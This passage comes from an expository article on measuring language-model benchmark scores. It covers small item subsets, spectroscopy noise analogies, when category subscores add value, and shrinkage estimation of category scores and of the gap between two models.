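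Selecting items did help when the subset had only 10. On MMLU, the selection method tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 12.5 points between two models' scores to order them, compared with 20 for random sampling. The advantage of selection disappeared as the subsets grew. With about 250 items from MMLU or MMLU-Pro, random sampling was competitive with the other methods, and all of them could order models 2 points apart. With 1,000 items, the method that had been best with 10 was the worst.

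Putting two models in the right order 80% of the time requires a much smaller true gap than detecting a significant difference with 80% power. Guessing already gives the right order half the time, so a gap of 0.84 standard errors is enough to raise that to 80%, while a significant result with 80% power requires a gap of 2.80 standard errors. With $\sigma_D = 0.4$ and a random sample of 250 items, these gaps are about 2 and 7 points.

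Small benchmark subsets are poorly suited to comparing models with similar scores, which are the models people most want to compare. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, and no method could reliably order those pairs with 25 items.

Yauney and colleagues tested methods that choose one subset for all models, so their results don't directly contradict those of Hofmann and colleagues for adaptive selection. Hofmann and colleagues also found that tinyBenchmarks produced less steady scores than random sampling with 100 items. But they tested models in training, whose abilities change a great deal. It is uncertain how well their method would separate two finished models that are nearly tied.

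Adaptive selection also loses some of the benefit of pairing, because two models may answer different items. Comparing their scores then depends on the estimated item difficulties, and errors in those estimates add to the error in the gap. Sida Wang doubts that item-level estimates are reliable when prediction noise is high. The method also can't estimate how difficult an item is if none of the 102 original models solved it, and a new model better than all of them is soon given such items.

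These methods are most useful for saving money. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes an adaptive method that uses more items to compare close competitors and fewer where the order is already clear. With early stopping, the method used 32% fewer items than an adaptive test of fixed length.

Using fewer items to estimate the overall score doesn't make category scores more precise. An adaptive test selects items that are informative about overall ability, so it may include hardly any from a category such as law. Running a separate adaptive test in each category avoids this but leaves each test fewer items to choose from. Subsets that Yauney and colleagues selected within individual subtasks were also somewhat worse at predicting how models would rank on new items.

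### Longer exposures and second beams

A spectroscopist can also reduce noise without widening the slit, most simply by measuring for longer. In *Rapid, Broadband, Optical Spectroscopy of Cold Radicals* (2025), a single measurement of how much light a sample absorbed had a noise level of 0.0090. Averaging 13,198 measurements reduced it to 0.000073, close to the 0.000078 that the square-root rule predicts. Without a correction to the spectrum, the noise began to level off below about 0.0002 because another source of error became important. Similarly, averaging more runs of a language model stops reducing the noise once only data noise remains.

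Double-beam instruments reduce flicker noise in the same way that pairing reduces noise from shared difficulty. If the lamp brightens, the sample and reference readings both rise, so comparing them cancels the change. According to LibreTexts' *Double Beam Instruments for Absorption Spectroscopy*, this greatly improves the signal-to-noise ratio.

In *Quantum-noise-limited optical frequency comb spectroscopy* (2011), the laser noise was about 100 times the photon noise, and a balanced pair of beams reduced noise 600-fold at the frequency the researchers used. O'Haver's *Signal-to-noise ratio of UV-visible absorption spectrophotometry* explains that when a sample absorbs very little light, flicker is more likely than photon or detector noise to limit the measurement.

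A second beam can't cancel photon noise, though. In the University of Maryland simulation of slit width, each beam has its own independent random noise, just as each model has its own prediction noise. Comparing two beams or two models removes what the measurements share but keeps the independent noise of both.

A longer exposure reduces a spectrometer's noise without widening the slit, because it collects new photons. The error keeps falling until some other source of noise dominates. Running language models again also reduces noise without merging categories, but it only produces new answers to the same items, so the error from sampling a limited number of items remains. If one model's true lead over another has a standard deviation of 30 points across items, the standard error for a category of 100 items can't fall below 3 points, however many times the models run.

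Evaluators can pair two models' results years later if someone kept the models' answers to each item. A second beam is harder to add afterwards, because a spectroscopist who measured only one beam has no record of how the lamp flickered.

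## Estimating small categories with help from the others

A model's scores in other categories help predict how it will do in a small one. If a model gets 85% in physics and 80% in mathematics, a score of 40% on 20 chemistry items is probably due partly to bad luck. An evaluator can use the other scores to improve the chemistry estimate without collecting new items or paying for more runs. If the other categories predict chemistry well enough, there may be little point in publishing a separate chemistry score.

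### When a category score adds something to the total

Educational testers have long studied this problem because students and teachers want to know which parts of a test went badly. *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value* (Feinberg and Wainer, 2014) points out that a subscore (the score on one part of a test) isn't worth reporting if it is too unreliable or gives no information beyond the total score.

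In *When Can Subscores Have Value*, Haberman (2005) proposed reporting a subscore only if the observed subscore estimates a student's true subscore with a smaller average squared error than the observed total does. The true subscore is the average the student would get over endless similar questions.

To compare the two, start from the crudest possible estimate, which gives every student the group average. Using the observed subscore removes a share of that estimate's squared error equal to the subscore's reliability, $R_{\text{sub}}$. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between students. Using the total removes a share $r^2R_{\text{total}}$, where $r$ is the correlation between true subscores and true totals. Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, gives the resulting rule, which in these symbols is

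$$R_{\text{sub}} > r^2 R_{\text{total}}.$$

If the subscore's reliability is 0.70 and the total's is 0.90, the subscore passes only if $r$ is below 0.88. At a higher correlation, the total predicts the true subscore better than the subscore itself does, because the total has much less noise.

In practice, many subscores fail. Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value*, found from real and simulated test data that to pass, a subscore generally needs about 20 items and a correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85, after correcting for measurement error. Benton (2012), in *Calculating the number of marks needed in a subtest to make reporting*, gives a stricter guideline. On a test with 180 marks, there is little point in reporting subscores based on fewer than 30 marks, and it may take 50 or 60 to be confident that they add value.

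These numbers don't apply directly to benchmarks, because reliability depends on how much the test-takers differ. The test-takers in a benchmark are models, which may differ widely or be nearly tied. The next table gives the highest correlation at which a category score still passes Haberman's test, for a benchmark the size of MMLU-Pro. It assumes $\sigma_D = 0.4$ and the same spread of true scores in the category as in the total. All the models answer the same items, so the relevant error in one model's score is $\sigma_D/\sqrt{2n}$.

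| Items in the category | Models' true scores vary by 10 points | Models' true scores vary by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 859 | 0.996 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 26 | 0.87 | 0.34 |

On a leaderboard that mixes weak and strong models, a category of 100 items passes unless its scores are almost perfectly correlated with the total, but among models of similar ability it passes only if its scores are much less correlated with the total.

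The test's result is uncertain. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) notes that Haberman's method uses reliabilities and correlations estimated from a sample of test-takers but doesn't allow for chance error in those estimates. That omission matters little with thousands of models, but ten leading models are far too few to estimate a correlation well.

A rough subscore can also be useful when it fails Haberman's test. In *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions* (1957), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser discussed the choice between measuring one thing precisely and measuring many things roughly in the same testing time. They called it the bandwidth–fidelity dilemma, after terms from communications engineering. They thought that broad, rough information could be the better choice if later information could correct the mistakes it led to. A developer looking for a new model's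 weaknesses is in that position, because they can easily write more items for a category that looks bad. A spectroscopist can similarly scan a whole spectrum quickly and then spend longer on the lines that seem interesting. Someone publishing a ranking of models by legal skill has no second stage of testing in which to correct mistakes.

### How closely benchmark scores move together

The correlation $r$ in Haberman's test is high for many language model benchmarks. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, used factor analysis, which explains the correlations between scores by one or more hidden abilities. The data were the scores of 3,792 models on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard and of 1,543 models on the second. A single general ability accounted for 84% of the variance in MMLU scores on the first leaderboard, but only 55% for the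 mathematics benchmark GSM8K. The second leaderboard had even larger differences:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Variance explained by general ability |
|---|---|---|
| BBH | Assorted difficult reasoning tasks | 96% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects | 91% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 71% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 36% |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 34% |
| MATH level 5 | Competition mathematics | 26% |

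Federiakin concludes that the benchmarks share one general factor, but that factor leaves a good deal unexplained. On the first leaderboard, the one-factor model fit the data poorly. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K still correlated at 0.40 after allowing for general ability, probably because MMLU includes many science and mathematics questions. The figures also depend on how the leaderboard scales its scores. When Federiakin used scores corrected for guessing, general ability explained 43% of the variance in GPQA instead of 71%.

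Subjects within one benchmark are more alike than separate benchmarks are. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) analysed the scores of 5,452 models on MMLU's 57 subjects using principal components, which are common patterns of high and low scores. Two patterns were enough to explain 90% of the variance, compared with eight for a more varied collection of 118 models and 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards. Smola wanted to save money by running a new model on a few well-chosen benchmarks and predicting its other scores.

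This seems to leave very little for a breakdown by subject to show. Suppose that models' scores in an MMLU subject have a standard deviation of 15 points. The unexplained 10% of the variance then corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.7 points. In a subject with 100 items, chance error could easily make up half of that unexplained variance.

But two models with similar overall scores can have different strengths even if the correlation across thousands of models is high. Most of the variance on a public leaderboard comes from the difference between weak and strong models, which is irrelevant when comparing two models that tie overall. Suppose general ability varies by 15 points between models, and each model's true score in a subject differs from its general ability by 3 points. The correlation between true subject scores and general ability is then 0.98. Two models with the same general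 ability would still typically differ by 4.2 points in any one subject ($3\sqrt{2}$), which is more than the 3.8 points detectable in an average MMLU-Pro subject. The skill differences between GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are therefore compatible with Smola's results.

### Shrinkage

An evaluator can combine the category's own score with a prediction from other scores. Haberman also considered estimates that combine the subscore with the total, and statisticians use the same idea to estimate quantities for small populations. In 1979, Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published a method for estimating incomes in places where a survey had reached few people. It moves each place's survey result toward a value predicted from other information, and moves noisier results further. This is called shrinkage, and the wider field is small area estimation.

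For a benchmark category with observed score $z$ and predicted score $m$, the Fay–Herriot estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \gamma z + (1-\gamma)\,m, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+d}.$$

Here $d$ is the sampling variance, the squared standard error of the observed score, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of true category scores around their predictions. If predictions are usually accurate, $\sigma^2$ is small and the estimate stays near the prediction. If the category has many items, $d$ is small and the estimate stays near the observed score.

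Suppose a model gets 90% in a category of 27 items, its other results predict 70%, and true scores typically differ from predictions by 10 points, so $\sigma = 0.10$. At an accuracy of 70%, the sampling variance is $0.7\times0.3/27$, or 0.0078. The weight $\gamma$ is then $0.01/0.0178$, or 0.56, and the estimate is

$$0.56\times90\% + 0.44\times70\% \approx 81\%.$$

The prediction has the same effect as 21 extra items on which the model scored 70%, because $0.7\times0.3/0.10^2 = 21$. The typical error falls from 8.8 points to 6.6, as it would if the category had 48 items instead of 27. When the prediction is more accurate, the estimate gives much less weight to the observed score. The table gives the estimate, in percent, for a model that scores 90% when the prediction is 70%.

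| Items in the category | Predictions typically off by 10 points | Predictions typically off by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.5 | 70.8 |
| 27 | 81.3 | 72.1 |
| 100 | 86.5 | 76.0 |
| 859 | 89.5 | 85.7 |

The estimate depends on how the evaluator calculates $d$. Using the observed 90% instead of the predicted 70% would give a sampling variance of 0.0033, a weight of 0.75 and an estimate of 85%. A model that got all 27 items right would have an estimated sampling variance of zero, so its score wouldn't shrink, even though perfect scores in small categories are some of the most likely to be lucky.

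The evaluator can estimate $\sigma^2$ from the results by taking the average squared difference between observed and predicted scores and subtracting the average sampling variance. The subtraction removes the scatter due to chance, leaving the scatter of true scores around their predictions. The estimate requires a reasonable number of categories.

### Does it work on language models?

The gains in practice have ranged from small to substantial, depending mostly on how good the prediction was. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) tested shrinkage on small language models such as Gemma-2b and Mistral-7B. They repeatedly drew a few questions from each category of a large benchmark and compared their estimates with the model's accuracy on all the questions. The table gives squared error as a fraction of the raw category score's.

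| Items drawn per category | Prediction alone | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

The prediction alone was better than the raw score with 10 items and much worse with 50, while shrinkage was better than both at every size. The gains from shrinkage were modest, equivalent to about 2 extra items per category at 10 items, where the ratio was 0.81, and about 8 extra at 50. Shrinkage reduced typical error, as opposed to squared error, by between 7% and 10%.

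Their predictions used each model's identity, its stated probabilities for its answers, and the text of the questions. The text contributed little. The predictions for a given model were about the same in every category, so the method in effect pulled each category's estimate toward the model's overall performance. That works only if the model is about equally good at everything. On a set of text-writing tasks from BIG-bench, whose categories were mostly large, the predictions were so poor that shrinkage raised the squared error by 60%.

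Kawano and colleagues got a larger improvement by adding better information. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 task types from five benchmarks. They drew 932 of the 9,324 questions, about 27 per task type, and repeated this 100 times. They also knew what share of about 2,200 earlier models had answered each question correctly, and they used this measure of difficulty in two ways.

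First, they corrected for lucky draws by lowering phi-4's score in a task type if the 27 questions drawn from it were easier for earlier models than the type's other questions. Second, they predicted phi-4's score in each task type from the type's average difficulty and shrank the corrected score toward that prediction. Their full method also shrank the scores of task types from the same benchmark toward each other.

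| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.082 |
| Shrinkage toward the average of all task types | 0.080 |
| Correction for difficulty, no shrinkage | 0.074 |
| Correction, and shrinkage toward the score predicted from difficulty | 0.061 |
| The same, with task types grouped by benchmark | 0.059 |

Pooling the task types without outside information barely helped, probably because phi-4's accuracy varies so much between tasks that its average is a poor prediction for any one of them. If true scores vary by 25 points around the average, the score of a 27-item category gets a weight of about 0.9, and shrinkage changes it very little. With the difficulty data, the error fell by 28%. That helped almost as much as drawing twice as many questions, which would have reduced the raw error to 0.056.

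Worse outside information gave smaller gains. When they replaced the difficulty data with the answers of a single earlier model, the full method had an error of 0.070 or 0.072, depending on the model. Applying the whole correction for lucky draws with this weak predictor raised the error to about 0.105, because the single model's answers added more noise than they removed. Their method avoids this by estimating from the data how much of the correction to apply.

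The improvement is likely to be smaller than 28% for an evaluator who has already run every item in a category and wants to know how a model would do on new questions. Kawano and colleagues estimated phi-4's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from a sample of that set. An evaluator interested in new questions can't correct for a lucky draw in the same way, because nobody knows how difficult the unwritten questions are. Earlier models' scores on the existing items don't solve this, because if those items happen to be easy, both the new model's score and the prediction will be too high.

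Information from other evaluations can also help. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) studied companies that buy the same AI model and each test it on their own users, grouped by traits such as age and sex. Combining summary results across companies improved the group estimates in every setting tested, even with only one other company. The companies would not need to share individual records.

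The best method differs between datasets, so an evaluator needs a way to choose. In a second study, Kawano and colleagues used people's ratings of chatbot responses, on a scale of 1 to 100, in 63 groups. Shrinkage with all the available information lowered the typical error from 2.5 to 1.5 points. Grouping related categories, which had helped with phi-4, raised it to 1.7. They chose between methods by cross-validation, fitting each method on part of the sample and comparing its estimates with raw scores from the rest. Those raw scores are noisy too, so an ordinary comparison overstated the error of the chosen method fourfold. After they subtracted the expected noise, the estimated error was within about 7% of the true one.

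### Very small samples

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations with fewer than 20 results per category. In its multilevel statistical models, each benchmark's accuracy varies around the average for its domain, such as coding or reasoning, and each domain's average varies around the AI model's overall average. The framework models accuracy on a log-odds scale, which keeps estimates between 0 and 100%. It estimates all the levels together, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark also lowers the estimate for another.

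The framework can also account for a pattern in agents' results on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants. Agents usually passed all 10 runs of a task or failed all 10. A statistical model with a separate success rate for each task fit these results better than one that gave all tasks of the same difficulty the same rate.

Luettgau and colleagues don't test their estimates against known true scores, so it isn't clear how much the method improves accuracy with very small samples. In their comparison of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two benchmarks on which the models clearly differed had 1,000 and 3,270 items, enough that shrinkage hardly affects the results.

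With little data, these estimates depend heavily on the starting assumptions. In the GPT-4o example, the starting assumption is that benchmarks in the same domain differ by roughly 0.1 on the log-odds scale, or about 2.5 points near an accuracy of 50%. If $\sigma$ stayed at 0.1, the results from a 20-item benchmark would get a weight of about 5%, and its estimate would come almost entirely from the other benchmarks. Four small benchmarks might not provide enough data to correct this assumption, though many benchmarks could.

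Their rule for comparing models is also debatable. They treat two models as different if their 95% intervals don't overlap, and as equivalent if one interval lies completely inside the other. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, the no-overlap rule requires a gap 41% larger than an ordinary significance test does. The equivalence rule can be met simply because one model has very few results and therefore a very wide interval.

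### What shrinkage costs

Shrinkage reduces the average error across all categories but biases the estimate for each one. This makes the estimates less accurate for categories that really are unusual. Suppose the model that scored 90% on 27 items has a true accuracy of 90% in that category, although its other results predict 70%. Over repeated samples, the shrunk estimate would average 81%, almost 9 points too low. Its typical error would be 9.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the raw score.

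In general, shrinkage improves the estimate for a category if

$$|\theta - m| < \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma}},$$

where $\theta$ is the true score. With 27 items and $\sigma = 0.10$, the limit is about 17 points. If true scores follow a bell curve around their predictions, shrinkage helps in nine categories out of ten and hurts in the tenth. Unfortunately, the tenth is the kind of exception that people read a breakdown to find. Smoothing a noisy spectrum has a similar drawback, since averaging each reading with its neighbours reduces noise but also flattens sharp lines.

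Fogliato and colleagues warn that someone interested in only a few categories shouldn't try to minimise the average error over all categories. They also warn that their intervals, which are designed to contain the true score in 95% of categories on average, can miss more often in unusual categories. A law firm that reads only the law score therefore can't rely on the 95% figure.

Shrinkage also doesn't correct for a biased selection of items. Kawano and colleagues simulated a sample in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely as others to be included. As the sample grew, the bias didn't decrease, but the intervals became narrower and missed the true value more often.

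### Shrinking the gap between two models

Shrinking each model's score separately can give a misleading gap between models. Suppose model A scores 90% and model B scores 70% on the same 27 items, and both scores are shrunk toward a shared prediction of 80% with $\sigma = 0.10$. The estimates are about 86% and 74%, so the gap falls from 20 points to about 13. The statistical model in *HiBayES* pulls the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet toward each other in this way, because it treats the two models as draws from one distribution. This is sensible if the models are probably similar, but the amount of shrinkage depends on how much single scores vary, which isn't the relevant quantity for a gap.

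Separate shrinkage can also be too weak. Categories often differ widely in difficulty, so true scores might vary by 25 points around each model's average while A's lead varies by only 5. With 27 items per category, shrinking each score toward its model's average keeps about 89% of the difference between the observed gap and the overall gap. Shrinking the gap directly, with $\sigma_D = 0.4$, keeps only 30%. Most of the variation in scores comes from difficulty, which both models share, so that variation is no reason to trust a large gap in a small category.

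When the aim is to tell two models apart, it therefore makes more sense to start from the paired gap. If $d_k$ is the observed gap in category $k$, $d$ the overall gap and $\tau$ the variation in the true lead between categories, the estimate is

$$\hat\delta_k = \gamma_k d_k + (1-\gamma_k)\,d, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\text{SE}_k^2}.$$

Suppose A leads by 1 point overall and by 6 points in law. The next table gives the estimated lead in law and its typical error, in percentage points, again with $\sigma_D = 0.4$. The errors don't include uncertainty in $\tau$ or in the overall gap.

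| Variation in the lead (τ) | Law has 859 items | Law has 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 ± 0.8 | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.4 ± 1.1 | 2.0 ± 1.8 |
| 5 | 5.7 ± 1.3 | 4.0 ± 3.1 |
| No shrinkage | 6.0 ± 1.4 | 6.0 ± 4.0 |

Shrinkage would barely change the subject gaps between calme and Reflection, because their true gap varies by about 9 points across MMLU-Pro's subjects. For two versions of one model, the gap may hardly vary. If so, the best estimate for every subject is close to the overall gap, and the breakdown adds almost no information.

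An evaluator can estimate $\tau$ from the observed gaps in the same way as $\sigma$. If the gaps in 14 subjects have a standard deviation of 2.4 points and each gap has a standard error of 1.36 points, $\tau$ is about 2. The estimate is rough with only 14 subjects, so it is worth trying several values, as in the table.

We can use these estimates to judge whether A is better in law, but not to show that A's lead in law differs from its lead elsewhere. If A leads by 2 points overall, $\tau$ is 1, and the two models tie exactly on 100 law items, the estimated lead in law is 1.9 points, with an error of about 1 point. Nearly all of the evidence for that lead comes from other subjects. A law firm might reasonably use the estimate, but a developer looking for differences between subjects should test the raw gaps with $Q$. Shrinking every gap toward zero, rather than toward the overall lead, wouldn't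 add power either, because it reduces the gap and its standard error by the same factor.

None of these studies measured how accurately shrinkage estimates the gap between two models. The difficulty data that helped so much with phi-4 would probably help less here, because a hard category tends to lower both models' scores and much of that effect cancels in the gap. A better predictor might be the gap between the same two models on another benchmark's law questions, or between earlier versions of them. Until someone tests this, an evaluator who publishes shrunken gaps should also publish the raw gaps and their standard errors, so that readers can see how much of each estimate comes from the category itself.
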